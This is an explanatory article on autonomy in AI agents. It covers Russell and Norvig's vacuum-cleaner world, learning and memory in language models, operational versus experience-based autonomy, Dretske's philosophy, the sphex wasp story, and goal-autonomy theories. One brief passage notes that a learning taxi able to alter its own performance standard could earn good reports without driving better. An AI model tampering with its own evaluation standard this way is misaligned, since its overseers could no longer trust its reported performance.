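# Autonomy in artificial agents: built-in knowledge versus learned experience

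## Agents, percepts and two meanings of "autonomous"

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Thermostats, robots, chess programs and language models that edit files on someone's computer are all agents. Agents can be more or less autonomous, or independent, but writers on AI disagree about what they are independent from. In one textbook tradition, autonomy is independence from the designer's prior knowledge, so an agent is more autonomous the more its own experience determines what it does (experience-based autonomy). Engineers and regulators more often mean independence from people, and call a system autonomous when it works without anyone steering it or approving its actions (operational autonomy). Others use the word only for agents with their own goals (goal autonomy).

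### A vacuum cleaner with two squares

Much of the vocabulary comes from Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. A percept is what an agent's sensors deliver at one moment. The percept sequence is everything the agent has perceived so far. In the third edition of the chapter Russell and Norvig explain the other terms with a made-up world of two squares, A on the left and B on the right, either of which may be dirty. A vacuum cleaner perceives which square it is on and whether there is dirt there. It can move left, move right, suck up dirt or do nothing. Here is the start of a list of what one simple cleaner does:

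| Percept sequence | Action |
|---|---|
| A, clean | Move right |
| A, dirty | Suck |
| B, clean | Move left |
| B, dirty | Suck |
| A, clean; then A, clean | Move right |
| A, clean; then A, dirty | Suck |

The agent function is the complete list, with a line giving the action for every possible percept sequence. It is a mapping f: P* → A, where P* is the set of all finite sequences of percepts and A is the set of actions. The agent program is the code or mechanism that carries out the function, and it can be far smaller. There are four possible percepts at each step, so a cleaner that runs for 1,000 steps has an agent function with more than 10⁶⁰² lines. Its program needs only three lines: if the square is dirty, suck; otherwise, if on A, move right; if on B, move left.

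To judge the cleaner, someone outside it has to choose a performance measure, a rule for scoring what happens in the environment. If the designer rewards the amount of dirt collected, the best strategy is to tip the dirt back onto the floor and collect it again. Russell and Norvig instead award one point for each clean square at each time step, over a life of 1,000 steps. Suppose that both squares start dirty, that the cleaner starts on A, and that points are counted after every action. The cleaner sucks, moves right and sucks again, and from the third step on both squares are clean. It ends with 1,998 points, and no agent could do better from that start. It then keeps moving between the two clean squares for the rest of its life, which this measure does not penalize. With a penalty of one point per move, the same cleaner ends with 1,000 points, while one that stops after its third action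 gets 1,997.

The cleaner needs two kinds of information to stop at the right moment. The first is in its percept sequence, which shows that it has seen A clean and now sees B clean. The second is built-in knowledge, which is information about the environment that the agent has before its first percept. Here, the designer has built in the general fact that clean squares stay clean in this world.

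The right action depends on both the agent's percepts and its built-in knowledge. A cleaner that starts on B and finds it clean has no percept of A yet, so it should go and check A. A cleaner that has already perceived A, but was built for a house where dirt comes back, should return there from time to time. Russell and Norvig define a rational agent as one that, for every possible percept sequence, picks the action with the highest expected score, given those percepts and whatever built-in knowledge it has. Their fourth edition also includes built-in knowledge in its basic description of how agents choose actions, where the third mentioned only the percept sequence.

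### Ways of learning

When the cleaner remembers that A is clean, it records the current state of the floor but does not change how it deals with floors, so it has not yet learned in the usual sense. In Russell and Norvig's example of learning, a cleaner learns to predict where and when new dirt will appear. It could then plan its rounds using those predictions.

One way to do this is to update a prior, the probabilities an agent assigns before it has any evidence. Suppose the designer supplies two hypotheses about square B: it is busy, and dirty on half of all visits, or it is quiet, and dirty on one visit in ten. The cleaner starts with a probability of 50% for each. After each visit it applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each hypothesis's probability by how likely that hypothesis made what the cleaner found, then rescaling the results to add up to one. If B is dirty on the first visit, the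 probability of "busy" rises to 83%, and a second dirty visit raises it to 96%. If the designer had thought a busy square unlikely and set its prior at 10%, the same two visits would raise it to only 36% and then 74%. After five dirty visits in a row, though, both cleaners put "busy" above 99%. With enough experience, Russell and Norvig write, a rational agent's behaviour can become effectively independent of its prior knowledge. In this example that is true of the starting probabilities, but the two hypotheses still come from the designer.

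Reinforcement learning can work without explicit hypotheses. The agent tries actions, receives a reward or penalty, and shifts towards the actions that were rewarded. Russell and Norvig divide a learning agent into four parts, which they illustrate with an automated taxi. The performance element chooses actions, such as a fast left turn across three lanes. The critic compares the result, other drivers swearing, with a fixed standard and reports that it was bad. The learning element then changes the performance element, here by adding a rule against such turns. The problem generator proposes experiments, such as trying the brakes on different road surfaces, because an agent that always does what currently looks best may never find anything better. The agent must not be able to change the standard, because the taxi could then get good reports without driving any better.

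Language models, the programs behind current chatbots and coding agents, learn in stages. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes these stages for a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. In the first, pretraining, the model practises predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Training improves these predictions by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature, and the team credit this stage with most of a model's knowledge. Mid-training continues the same exercise on about 1.9 trillion tokens chosen more carefully, including records of agents carrying out tasks.

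In post-training, by contrast, the model acts in an environment such as a search engine or a simulated user, a verifier scores the outcome, and the training procedure updates the weights to favour what succeeded. This is again reinforcement learning. For the largest model, the K2 Team trained five specialists this way, in areas such as search and tool use, and merged them into one model. They then trained the merged model on demonstrations to fix weaknesses found in testing.

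It is hard to say whether a model's training counts as experience in the textbook's sense. The model changed in response to data, and in post-training it also acted and received feedback. But the developers chose the data and the tests, and what the model learned is already built into it when a customer gives it its first task.

A model's weights usually stay fixed once it is in use, but it can still learn within a conversation. If a user explains a house style in the first message, the model can write in that style an hour later because the explanation is still part of its input. Researchers call this in-context learning. The position paper *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (2026) contrasts it with in-weight learning, which changes the model's weights, and favours combining the two, with the weights updated less often.

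A model loses what it learns in context when the context ends, unless something saves it, which is why agents use stored memory. The survey *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) gives a general form in which the agent's output is a function, with weights θ, of the current observation and whatever the agent retrieves from an external store M. The agent writes to M as it runs, so M changes from one interaction to the next while θ does not. The design is close to the skeleton program in Russell and Norvig's 1995 chapter, which updates a memory with each new percept and then consults it to choose an action.

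Researchers disagree about whether this counts as learning. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) argues that it does not. Widely deployed agents keep their experience in external stores because nobody can yet update weights continually and reliably, and the paper treats these stores as an engineering substitute for durable learning. A skill kept as text works only while the agent can find the text, and anything new still has to come from the same frozen model. *Route to Remember* (2026) reports more mixed results. Its best method for training memories into the weights beat every text-based method in the comparison, but it lost older facts as new ones came in and made up answers about things that had never been recorded. Retrieval from a text store hardly declined in accuracy as the questions reached further back in time.

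Where an agent's memory is stored probably matters less for its autonomy than these papers suggest. If a note from last week changes what the agent does today, past experience is shaping its behaviour, provided the notes count as part of the agent.

### The 1995 footnote

In 1995, Russell and Norvig defined a system as autonomous to the extent that its own experience determines its behaviour. In a footnote, they acknowledged that people also call a machine such as a driverless vehicle autonomous when nobody is directly controlling it, and explained that their own sense of the word was "stronger".

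Russell and Norvig's chapter illustrates the difference with a clockmaker who knows that a customer will travel from California to Australia on a certain date, and who builds in a mechanism that moves the hands by six hours at the right moment. The clock adjusts correctly without anyone touching it, but Russell and Norvig deny it autonomy because the intelligence seems to belong to the designer. They take the same view of a program that looks up each action in a finished table. The program consults its entire percept sequence every time, but someone else has already worked out all the responses.

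The sense they set aside in the footnote is now at least as common as their own. Poole and Mackworth's rival textbook defines an autonomous agent, in *Agents Situated in Environments*, as one that acts in the world without human intervention. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent with low autonomy as one that pauses for approval at frequent checkpoints.

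The older sense is still used alongside the newer one, sometimes in the same paper. In *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, Raji and Bashir (2026) review research on governing "agentic" AI, which they describe as reaching its goals with little or no human oversight. They later report that many authors in the field rely on Russell and Norvig's account of autonomy, and they quote the passage about relying on prior knowledge, without noting that it concerns something other than human oversight.

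The difference is easiest to see in machines that have one kind of autonomy and little of the other. Argo is an international network of floats that measure the ocean, with about 4,000 active according to Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *ARGO* (2026). A small computer in each float runs a fixed routine, described in the Argo Program's *What does an Argo float do?* The float sinks to 1,000 metres and drifts for about nine days, then drops to 2,000 metres and rises slowly to the surface, measuring temperature, pressure and conductivity on the way. It sends its data to a satellite and sinks again. The cycle takes ten days and repeats until the float stops working, usually after four or five years. *The Argo revolution*, an article on a US government climate site, calls the float an "autonomous floating robot". Fisheries and Oceans Canada lists a model called the Autonomous Profiling Explorer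 on the same page that describes the float sinking to its "pre-programmed depth".

The description is fair by the footnote's standard, since nobody is steering the float. By Russell and Norvig's own standard, a float has almost no autonomy, because its hundredth dive follows the same program as its first, whatever it measured in between. Operators can intervene with over half of the floats by sending new mission instructions when they surface, but the float has not learned those instructions.

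Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can be set up the other way round. According to Anthropic's documentation, it saves notes for itself, based on the user's corrections and preferences, and loads them at the start of every conversation, so earlier sessions can change what it does in later ones. In Manual mode, however, it stops for the user's approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, as Anthropic's *permission modes* explains. An agent with months of notes may therefore still need approval to change a line of code. The notes determine some of its behaviour, but it is harder to say how much, compared with its training.

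Instead of Manual, interactive sessions in recent versions start by default in an "auto" mode, where a second model reviews actions in place of the user. In a terminal, pressing Shift+Tab once switches the session from auto to Manual. This sharply reduces the agent's operational autonomy but doesn't change what it has learned. The word "stronger" in the 1995 footnote is therefore a little misleading, because it implies that any agent autonomous in Russell and Norvig's sense must also be free of immediate human control. An agent that learns from every correction while it waits for permission is autonomous in their sense but still under that control.

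## Autonomy as behaviour determined by the agent's own experience

Russell and Norvig have defined autonomy in terms of experience since 1995, but their changes to the wording affect which agents qualify as autonomous.

### The definition from 1995 to the current edition

In 1995 Russell and Norvig introduced autonomy to address a gap in their account of rational agents. That account puts no limit on built-in knowledge, so an agent whose designer had foreseen everything could always do the right thing while ignoring its surroundings. Russell and Norvig held that such an agent lacks autonomy. They treated autonomy as a matter of degree, measured by how far the agent's own experience determines its behaviour.

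By its third edition, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* had reversed its definition to describe when an agent lacks autonomy. *Towards Self-constructive Artificial Intelligence* (2019), citing the 2010 printing, reproduces the sentence, in which an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on "the prior knowledge of its designer rather than on its own percepts". Taken literally, this definition counts too many agents as autonomous. The simple vacuum cleaner checks the floor before every action, and a phone that arrives in Sydney gets the local time from the network. Both rely on their percepts, but neither learns anything. The fourth edition fixes this by requiring the agent to rely on its own percepts "and learning processes".

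The fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook (2020) still appears to be the newest, since the 2024 Global Edition is also numbered as the fourth. The third edition's discussion of autonomy already omits the pre-set clock and the footnote on human control. In the fourth, Russell and Norvig no longer list lack of autonomy among their objections to agents that look up each action in a table.

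The later editions also derive autonomy from rationality. Russell and Norvig write that a rational agent should be autonomous because it should learn what it can to make up for incomplete or wrong prior knowledge. They accept that if the designer knows the environment completely and nothing in it is unpredictable, the agent acts correctly without needing to perceive or learn. They call such agents fragile but do not call them irrational.

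### The clock and who gets the credit

Russell and Norvig describe a clock pre-set to adjust itself for its owner's trip to Australia. The clock behaves faultlessly, but they object that the credit belongs to its maker. Its hands move at the right moment because the clockmaker knew the customer's plans, whereas a traveller resets a watch on landing after noticing the local time. If the trip is cancelled, a traveller who stays in California leaves the watch alone, but the clock still turns itself back six hours on the appointed day.

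Russell and Norvig offer this as an intuition and do not explain why the source of a correct action should matter. Seven years earlier, the philosopher Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) had set out a theory that would support their intuition.

Dretske asked how the meaning of an internal state could affect what a body does. When a soprano's high note shatters a glass, the pitch and loudness cause the break, and the meaning of the words has no effect. The same might be true of beliefs. If a brain state moves an arm through its electrical and chemical properties, its meaning seems to play no part. Saying that a woman took an umbrella because she thought it was raining would then explain nothing.

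Dretske's solution distinguishes two kinds of cause, which he illustrates with a thermostat. When the room cools, a metal strip bends and closes a circuit, which turns on the furnace. The cooling is the triggering cause, which explains why the furnace came on at that moment. The structuring cause is the electrician's wiring, which explains why the bending strip turns on the furnace rather than the lights. Dretske argues that reasons are structuring causes. They explain why a certain internal state causes a certain movement, whatever triggers it on a given day.

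Learning can turn the meaning of a state into a structuring cause. Suppose a young bird has a visual state, C, that normally occurs only when a butterfly with a certain orange pattern is in front of it. At first C has no settled effect on the bird's behaviour. Then the bird eats one of these butterflies, which is poisonous, and vomits. From then on C makes the bird turn away. C gained this control because of what it indicated, and a state that indicated a passing cloud would not have gained it. So the meaning of C helps to explain why C causes the bird to turn away. Once C has this role, it can also be wrong, because a harmless butterfly with the same pattern will also trigger C and the bird will be mistaken.

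The strip in the thermostat also indicates something, the temperature, and the electrician used it for that reason. But what the strip indicates explains the wiring only through what the electrician knew and wanted. The same is true of the mechanism inside the pre-set clock. On Dretske's theory, the good reasons for what the clock does are the clockmaker's.

Dretske's theory has an awkward consequence for instinct. Some moths inherit a tendency to dive when their ears pick up a bat's sonar. The state of the moth's ear indicates a bat, and the dive saves the moth's life, as it saved the lives of its ancestors. Yet the theory implies that the bird has a reason for turning away while the moth has none for diving. This looks arbitrary to critics, since the main difference seems to be that the bird's connection formed in a morning and the moth's formed over millions of years.

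Dretske accepts the conclusion. He argues that natural selection explains why the moths alive today are the ones with this connection, but not why this particular moth has it, which depends on the genes it inherited. He takes this point from Elliott Sober, who illustrates it with a classroom that admits only children who can read at a certain level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room reads that well, but not how any one child learned to read. In the bird, by contrast, what C indicated and what C came to cause are connected within a single life. Dretske can add that the moth's dive still has a biological function. People blink when something flies at their eyes, and few would insist that they blink for a reason of their own.

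This defence is open to challenge. Karen Neander argued against Sober that selection over many generations does help explain individual traits, because earlier rounds of selection change which variants are likely to arise next. Daniel Dennett, in "Do-It-Yourself Understanding" (1992), objected that it should not matter whether a system worked out its connections for itself or got them from evolution or an engineer, so long as the connections function in the same way.

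Dennett's objection is hard to answer when predicting what an agent will do next. Two moths with matching nervous systems would behave alike tonight even if one had learned to dive and the other had inherited the dive. Dretske's theory supports crediting the clock's success to its maker, but it gives an engineer no practical reason to prefer an agent that learned. Any such reason has to come from what happens when circumstances change.

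### The beetle and the wasp

An agent that relies on built-in assumptions succeeds only while they hold. Russell and Norvig's first example is a dung beetle, whose assumptions come from evolution rather than a designer. The beetle digs a nest, lays its eggs and fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance. If someone takes the ball away en route, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest.

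Later editions of Russell and Norvig's textbook add the example of the sphex, a digger wasp. The wasp leaves its paralysed prey at the entrance to its burrow, goes in to check the burrow, then comes out and drags the prey inside. If an entomologist moves the prey a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back to the entrance and checks again, even after dozens of repetitions. They conclude that the sphex cannot learn that its innate plan is failing.

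The wasp story is at best half true. Keijzer (2013) traced it back through the literature in *The Sphex story*. Cognitive scientists mostly took it from a 1963 book on the brain by Dean Wooldridge, an engineer. Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter quoted him repeatedly. Wooldridge seems to have found the story in a popular biology book of 1931 by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells, but he left out the end of their paragraph, which describes a second trial in which another wasp did change its behaviour.

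The experiment goes back to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who described it in 1879. An English translation appeared in *The Hunting Wasps* (1916). Fabre moved one wasp's cricket forty times, and every time the wasp went down into the burrow alone. He then tried a colony in another district. After two or three rounds, a wasp there seized the cricket by the antennae and dragged it straight in, and sooner or later its neighbours did the same. The next day, at another site, he again found wasps that went down alone every time. Fabre concluded that wasps that kept repeating the routine were the rule. In *More Hunting Wasps* he reports trying the same experiment on a wasp of a different genus, *Tachytes*, which persisted however often he repeated it.

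Others have repeated the test since. George and Elizabeth Peckham tried it on an American wasp around 1900. Gerard Baerends, Walter Teschner and Jane Brockmann later included it in systematic field studies. Keijzer reports these results:

| Experimenter | Wasps | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | *Sphex* wasps in several colonies | One wasp repeated the check forty times; wasps in another colony stopped after a few rounds |
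| The Peckhams, about 1900 | One *Sphex* wasp, tested on three days | It stopped after about four rounds on the first two days and seven on the last |
| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to twenty repetitions, then the wasp dragged the prey in |
| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | Three or four repetitions at most |
| Brockmann, 1985 | 31 *Sphex* wasps, with the prey moved up to 15 times | 12 repeated the check all 15 times, 10 broke off and dragged the prey in, 5 gave up looking for it, 4 did not finish for other reasons |

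Many wasps do repeat the burrow check when their prey is moved, but many also stop, and the repetition may be less foolish than it looks. Teschner noticed that some wasps go back inside to turn round and get into position to pull. Brockmann thought the routine was almost certainly adaptive, because prey easily gets stuck when a wasp pulls it in backwards. The sphex in Russell and Norvig's textbook carries a caterpillar, which is more typical of *Ammophila*, whereas Fabre's wasps carried crickets. The 2020 edition kept the story, seven years after Keijzer's paper.

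Keijzer's evidence, however, does not settle whether these wasps learn. A wasp that breaks off its routine after several failures could still be following an inherited program that includes this exit. The Peckhams' wasp took longer to break off on its last day than on its first, so it apparently did not learn from one day to the next. One of Teschner's wasps is better evidence of learning. Its caterpillar kept sliding away on a steep slope. After six failures, the wasp gripped the caterpillar in the middle, hauled it above the entrance and braked it with its legs while turning round. Baerends found that *Ammophila* wasps inspect their nests and adjust how much food they bring that day, and even the next, according to what they saw. This shows memory, though the rule for using it could still be innate.

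The flexibility argument applies to the vacuum cleaner as well as to the insects. The cleaner that stops after its third action scores 1,997 points if clean squares stay clean, but only 197 if fresh dirt falls on both squares just after the hundredth step, because it never acts again. A cleaner that could learn that dirt returns would lose fewer points. But a designer who foresaw the dirt could build in an occasional check without any learning, so the argument supports learning only for changes the designer did not foresee.

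Without the wasp example, Russell and Norvig lose their most vivid evidence that nature is full of hidden, rigid programs. The beetle example is weak support by itself. They name no observer for it, and Keijzer's evidence is about wasps.

### An agent that starts with nothing

Russell and Norvig argue that an agent should start with some built-in knowledge, because otherwise it would have to act at random until it had gathered some experience. A vacuum cleaner that knew nothing about its four actions would have a one-in-four chance of picking the right one at each step. If it started on square A with both squares dirty, it would have a 1-in-64 chance of choosing the best first three actions (suck, move right, suck). Acting at random would mostly waste the cleaner's time, but a taxi that had to discover braking this way might crash before it learned. Russell and Norvig point out that animals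 inherit enough reflexes to survive while they learn, and recommend the same combination of built-in knowledge and learning for machines.

Even when an agent acts at random, its designer has chosen its possible actions and the procedure by which results change its behaviour. The agent also needs a standard of success, which its percepts do not supply. A chess program may perceive that it has checkmated its opponent, but that percept does not indicate that checkmate is good. Russell and Norvig suggest that pain and hunger are standards of this kind, hard-wired into animals.

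An agent therefore cannot rely entirely on its own experience at the start, and the textbook does not require it to. The textbook recommends building in enough to get the agent started, then letting experience take over.

### Learning in place of hand-engineering

Another argument for learning is that it could save labour. As Russell and Norvig recount in the fourth edition of their textbook, Alan Turing estimated in 1950 how much work it would take to program an intelligent machine by hand, and concluded that a faster method seemed desirable. He proposed building machines that could learn and then teaching them.

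*Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves* (Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a DeepMind research programme with autonomy as its central ingredient. The researchers wanted agents to build their own internal models of the world, and to work out how to use them, with as little hand-engineering as possible. The paper replied to Brenden Lake and colleagues, who had listed what they thought humanlike intelligence requires, including a grasp of physics and of other minds, but had left open whether programmers should build in these abilities or agents should learn them.

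The two groups disagreed over a task in which a program sees one example of an unfamiliar handwritten character, from a collection called Omniglot, and has to produce new versions of it. Lake and colleagues had written a program with a built-in model of how pen strokes make up a character. Botvinick and colleagues preferred a neural network by Danilo Rezende and others, which had no built-in model of strokes but also produced plausible versions from a single example. The same design worked on pictures of human faces. Lake's group objected that the network needed extensive pretraining. Botvinick and colleagues answered that the stroke model also relied on a large store of experience, that of the people who wrote it.

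That answer fits the clock example. The clockmaker had to learn about the trip to Australia somehow, so knowledge built into one agent is often something another agent learned. Dretske would add that it matters which agent did the learning.

Botvinick and colleagues mainly argue that building knowledge into agents by hand will not scale. Programmers can borrow from physics and psychology, which are mature sciences, but nobody has a comparably detailed theory of human dialogue, Japanese cuisine or ice skating. They were right about dialogue, at least. Today's chatbots acquired most of their ability from text, without anyone writing down the rules of conversation for them.

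Botvinick and colleagues accepted some built-in knowledge but wanted it to stay generic, so that agents would learn the details of each domain. Successful image-recognition networks, for example, have a built-in assumption that a pattern is the same wherever it appears in the picture. Other networks, with built-in assumptions about how parts combine and interact, learned how physical systems behave and handled numbers of objects that had not appeared in training. Botvinick and colleagues admitted that learning from limited data was still a key challenge.

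Botvinick and colleagues use "autonomy" in nearly the same sense as Russell and Norvig, but their criterion is that the agent learned its models instead of having them written by hand. A network that trained for months in a laboratory and has not changed since can do well by that standard. By Russell and Norvig's definition, it does well only if its training counts as its own experience.

*Autonomous Industrial Management via Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a review of self-learning agents for industry, sets a stricter standard. Under this standard, an agent must explore unknown worlds and improve through interaction, and one that runs on a set of rules, or on a neural network trained on historical data, would probably not count as truly autonomous. Nor would a language model fresh from pretraining, since it was trained on a fixed body of text and has never acted on anything. This seems too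 strict as a reading of Russell and Norvig, who mention learning by watching how the world changes as well as learning from the effects of one's own actions.

### Ranking degrees of autonomy

In *Machine Autonomy*, a review of the field, Ezenkwu and Starkey (2019) tried to rank agents by their degree of autonomy. They call a system autonomous if someone could move it to an unknown domain, with suitable sensors and actuators, and it would learn to cope without any change to its algorithm. They object to the common view that an autonomous robot is one that works without ongoing human intervention. Under that view, a robot would qualify even if its designer had given it all the knowledge it would ever need, which Ezenkwu and Starkey want to call automation.

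Ezenkwu and Starkey cite an experiment in which neuroscientists rerouted the signals from a ferret's eyes into its auditory pathway. Over time, the auditory cortex came to process visual input. They infer that the brain uses a single learning algorithm for different senses, and that a machine could do so too. One experiment is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, but the inference explains why they emphasise generality so much.

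Their scheme has a threshold and a scale. To count as autonomous at all, a system must perceive, act, learn, keep track of its current situation and make decisions. Above that threshold they rank systems by four further attributes. A domain-independent system copes with new environments without reprogramming. A self-motivated one acts out of something like curiosity, with no task-specific rewards. A self-recovering one analyses its own failures and reorganizes itself, and the last attribute is the ability to identify goals that nobody has specified. They then checked seven published systems, all of which had passed the threshold:

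| System | Domain-independent | Self-motivated | Self-recovering | Identifies its own goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game player driven by curiosity | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Game player with evolved networks and a search for novelty | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Atari player trained by reinforcement learning | Yes | No | No | No |
| Simulated playground agent with curiosity and external rewards | No | Yes | No | No |
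| Navigation agent that imitates an expert | No | No | No | No |
| Robot in a spiral maze | No | No | No | No |
| Mobile robot with an evolved controller | No | No | No | No |

The curiosity-driven agent ranked ahead on autonomy, although it got only about 30% of the way through the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* with curiosity as its only reward. An agent can therefore be highly autonomous on this scale without performing well. It can also perform perfectly with no autonomy, as a pre-set clock does.

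The ranking is rough. Each "no" means only that the published work did not demonstrate the attribute, and Ezenkwu and Starkey say that nobody yet has good metrics for any of the four attributes. Their "yes" for the Atari player's domain independence is generous. The player learned seven games with the same algorithm, but it trained a new network for each one. The learning procedure carried over from game to game, but its designers had built that in. Ezenkwu and Starkey also note that the games in these studies resemble one another in the signals the agents receive and the scores they try to raise.

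Two of the four attributes, self-motivation and the identification of goals, depend little on how much an agent learns about its environment. Russell and Norvig's learning taxi works to a standard that it must not alter. It could become highly autonomous in the textbook's sense by learning every street and every driver's habits, and still score zero on both attributes.

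## Autonomy as having goals of one's own

Some researchers think learning is not enough for autonomy, because an agent such as Russell and Norvig's taxi may learn every method from experience and still pursue only goals that someone else chose. They are interested in goal autonomy, the capacity to generate or adopt goals for one's own reasons.

The complaint applies to most reinforcement learning. Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* that the reward fully determines an agent's behaviour, and that a human designer normally supplies the reward with a specific aim in mind. Most of these agents would learn nothing without a reward. An agent with a fixed reward should settle on the best behaviour for that reward and then stop changing, whereas children keep finding new things to try.

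But a machine's own goals have to come from somewhere. If its designer builds in motives instead of goals, the machine may still rely on the designer's knowledge, now through its motives.

### Adopting someone else's goal

In *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995), the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi distinguished executive autonomy from motivational autonomy. An agent with executive autonomy decides how to carry out a task, while one with motivational autonomy has its own goals. Castelfranchi later called motivational autonomy the true form of autonomy. Both kinds are relative to a particular other agent or the environment, and to a particular goal and the resources the agent needs (Castelfranchi and Falcone, *Founding Autonomy*, 2004). For example, a hospital robot might depend on the building manager to use the lifts but on nobody to choose its route.

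An agent that acts on its own goals can still do things for others by adopting their goals. Castelfranchi's lecture *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (2011) defines adoption as coming to have a goal because one believes that another agent has it. In the 1995 account, an agent adopts another's goal only as a means to one of its own.

Castelfranchi also described a "double filter" that protects the agent from influence. As Huber summarises it in *Considerations for Flexible Autonomy within BDI Intelligent Agent Architectures*, the agent must reason about incoming information before accepting it as a belief, and outside influences can change its goals only through its beliefs.

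Suppose the hospital robot is taking medicines from the pharmacy to a ward, and a nurse asks it to detour to the laboratory for blood samples. If the robot has only executive autonomy, it adds the request straight to its list of goals. It plans the new route, picks a lift and steers around the trolleys by itself, but anyone who can add to the list sets its goals.

In a robot built to Castelfranchi's design, the request can at most produce a belief that the nurse wants the samples collected. The robot checks whether the message is credible and relevant, then adopts the goal only if collecting the samples would serve a goal it already has. Suppose it has the goal of keeping its battery charged, and the nurse offers to clear the charging bay beside the laboratory. The robot now makes the detour because doing so will help it charge. If the nurse then reports that a colleague has already picked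 up the samples, the robot drops the goal, because it held that goal only on the assumption that the nurse wanted them collected.

The offer of a charging bay could not have persuaded the robot that a broken lift was working. Promises and threats do not change beliefs, a principle Castelfranchi calls Pascal's law. They can change goals, but only by changing what the agent expects to gain or lose.

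Requiring self-interest seems too strict, since a person who helps a stranger for the stranger's sake is hardly less autonomous than one who does it for money. By 2011 Castelfranchi allowed that agents could, in rare cases, adopt others' goals altruistically, and insisted that "self-motivated" does not mean "selfish". An autonomous agent can also adopt an order or a norm, but unlike a robot that merely obeys, it must have been able to disobey and have had some motive for complying.

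The robot's interest in its battery, however, came from its designer. Castelfranchi's 2011 list of the sources of goals includes a fixed set of engineered motives as well as those supplied by evolution. The blog post *Bounded autonomy* (2007) quotes a similar idea from a 1995 book by Castelfranchi and Rosaria Conte, that an autonomous agent must be able to generate new goals as means to its existing ones. Neither source requires the agent to have produced its first goals. The filters protect the robot from the nurse, but not from a designer who chose its motives before it was switched on. Castelfranchi can accept this because he treats autonomy as always relative to someone, so the robot is autonomous from the nurse but much less so from its designer.

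### Motivations as the source of goals

Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe contrast two views in *Autonomy*. On the first, autonomy is independence from others and comes in degrees. Their example is the work of Barber and Martin, who tie an agent's autonomy to its influence over a decision. An agent that decides alone has complete autonomy, one that shares the decision has less, and one with no say has none. If the robot, the nurse and the pharmacist had equal votes on the detour, the robot would have a third of the control.

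Luck and colleagues prefer the second view, that an agent is either autonomous or not, depending on whether it can generate its own goals. They consider independence a useful practical approximation of autonomy, but not the same thing. An agent is still autonomous if it needs help with a goal it generated itself, or if it chooses for itself to follow an expert's instructions.

They define autonomy within a framework called SMART, which sorts things by what they have:

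- An object has capabilities.
- An agent is an object that also has at least one goal.
- An autonomous agent is an agent that also has at least one motivation.

This use of "agent" is much broader than the usual one in AI, because the goal can be someone else's. A cup is an object, and becomes an agent when somebody uses it to hold tea. The chain of borrowed goals has to start somewhere, and Luck and colleagues start it with motivations, which are standing preferences that give rise to goals without describing any particular result. For example, greed might give rise to the goal of robbing a bank.

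They represent each motivation by its kind, its strength and whether that strength is fixed. In a simple version, the strongest motivation controls what the agent does. Suppose the hospital robot has a motivation for achievement, fixed at 0.5, and one for "hunger", which rises as the battery runs down. In the morning, hunger is 0.2. Achievement is stronger, so the robot turns down the detour and delivers its medicines. By the afternoon, hunger has reached 0.8, and the robot accepts the same request because the route passes a charger. The corridors and the request haven't changed, so the new answer must come from a change inside the robot.

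The nurse would have to treat a robot without motivations more like a cup that someone else is using. If Steve is using a cup as a paperweight and Mark wants it for tea, Mark can try to share it, ask Steve to release it, or take it and risk a quarrel. Similarly, the nurse could add the samples to the robot's round, negotiate with the pharmacist who sent it, or override the pharmacist's instructions. The nurse would need to persuade the robot itself only if it were autonomous, because an autonomous robot adopts a goal only if doing so serves its motivations.

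Luck and colleagues say that a robot riveting panels onto an aeroplane is autonomous if it has motivations such as hunger and achievement. This test draws a clear distinction, but a programmer could easily make the hospital robot pass it by adding a number that rises as the battery drains and a rule that uses it.

The problem of origins is also more serious for this account than for Castelfranchi's, because this one treats autonomy as absolute. Luck and colleagues say that an agent's motivations can be regarded as innate. The agent "generates" a goal by retrieving one from a repository of known goals, choosing whichever would best satisfy its motivations. If a designer supplies both the motivations and the repository, then the designer has supplied every goal the agent can pursue, and what happens to the agent affects only which of them it chooses.

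Huber objects that an agent would still count as autonomous by this definition even if an outside force completely dominated its motivations. He proposes instead counting the layers of reasoning and representation between outside influences and the agent's goals. A score of zero means that others can set the agent's goals directly, and an infinite score means that they cannot influence them at all. This is a reasonable measure of how well the robot can resist the nurse, but it is less useful for measuring the designer's influence. In Huber's example system, JAM, the agent reads its initial goals from a text file when it starts.

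Covrigaru and Lindsay, whom Huber also criticises, avoid the problem by holding that the origin of an agent's goals does not matter. They require the agent to have several top-level goals, some of which need continual upkeep, and to be free to choose among them. Like Dennett's reply to Dretske, this account is enough to predict what a robot will do, but it gives little reason to call the goals the robot's own.

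### Agents that set their own learning goals

Sigaud and colleagues equate autonomy with being autotelic, which means setting one's own goals and learning to achieve them from one's own learning signals. Reinforcement learning can do this if the agent, and not a person, supplies the goals and the rewards:

1. The agent has a goal space, a way of representing the outcomes it could aim for, such as arrangements of blocks on a table.
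2. It picks a goal from this space, taking account of what it can currently do.
3. It acts according to a policy that takes both the current situation and the goal as input, so the same blocks can prompt different movements under different goals.
4. It compares the outcome with the goal, and rewards itself if they match.
5. It adjusts the policy and picks another goal.

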